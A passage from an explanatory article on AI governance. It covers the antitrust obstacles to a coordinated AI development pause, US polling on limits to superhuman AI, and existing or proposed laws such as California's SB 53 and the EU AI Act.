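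Good intentions may not protect an AI pause from antitrust law. In the 1970s an American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, because Congress had chosen competition and a private group couldn't overrule that choice on grounds of safety. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued American carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution controls. An AI pause would have a better motive than the carmakers had, but it would also be an agreement among rivals to hold back technology.

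A company can still legally slow down on its own, as Anthropic has done, and companies can lobby together for a law that binds them all. They can usually also share safety research and develop technical standards, and the Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly for that purpose. They would take a greater legal risk if they used those meetings to agree on release dates.

The government could remove most of the antitrust obstacle. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could impose the same limit on every company, which would make an agreement unnecessary, or exempt a particular agreement from antitrust law. The government did something similar for medicine in 2020, when it used the Defense Production Act to let companies coordinate pandemic supplies and protected them from antitrust claims. Informal approval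 would be less reliable. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force behind the Accord, but state governments and customers could still sue.

Antitrust law partly explains why companies have accepted auditors instead of a shared pause, but a company that badly wanted a pause could have asked Congress for an exemption years ago.

### What voters want and what lawmakers have proposed

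Polls suggest that many Americans would accept much stronger limits. In a survey of 2,000 US adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, 64% said either that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or that it should never be developed. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for a ban. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which also favours tighter rules, 63% agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence and 16% disagreed.

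A 2025 Gallup poll is more persuasive because its sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had the opposite leaning and its question mentioned a drawback of regulation. The sponsor is a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Neither answer mentioned superintelligence or possible delays to cures, so the poll is weaker evidence for a ban.

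Lawmakers have so far been more cautious than these respondents. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the largest models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The department would also advise Congress on how to deal with superintelligence, but the bill would not ban it. The three bills that Amodei endorses in his second essay are meant to restrain China, not American companies. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports that calls for restrictions are growing.

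Existing laws regulate powerful models without limiting what they can do. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It covers general-purpose models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations. That excludes a program that reads mammograms, as supporters of narrow AI would want. It may also exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026, which Kaplan says used fewer operations. However, the law also counts later training, and Anthropic may count operations differently.

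The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for the most capable general models, which developers must test for serious risks. As passed in 2024, the Act also classed many medical devices that use AI as high-risk, so a narrow diagnostic tool can face checks that an ordinary chatbot does not. Those checks protect patients from faulty devices, and a law that favoured narrow medical AI would still need them. The Act does not combine a ban on superintelligence with an exemption for narrow AI.
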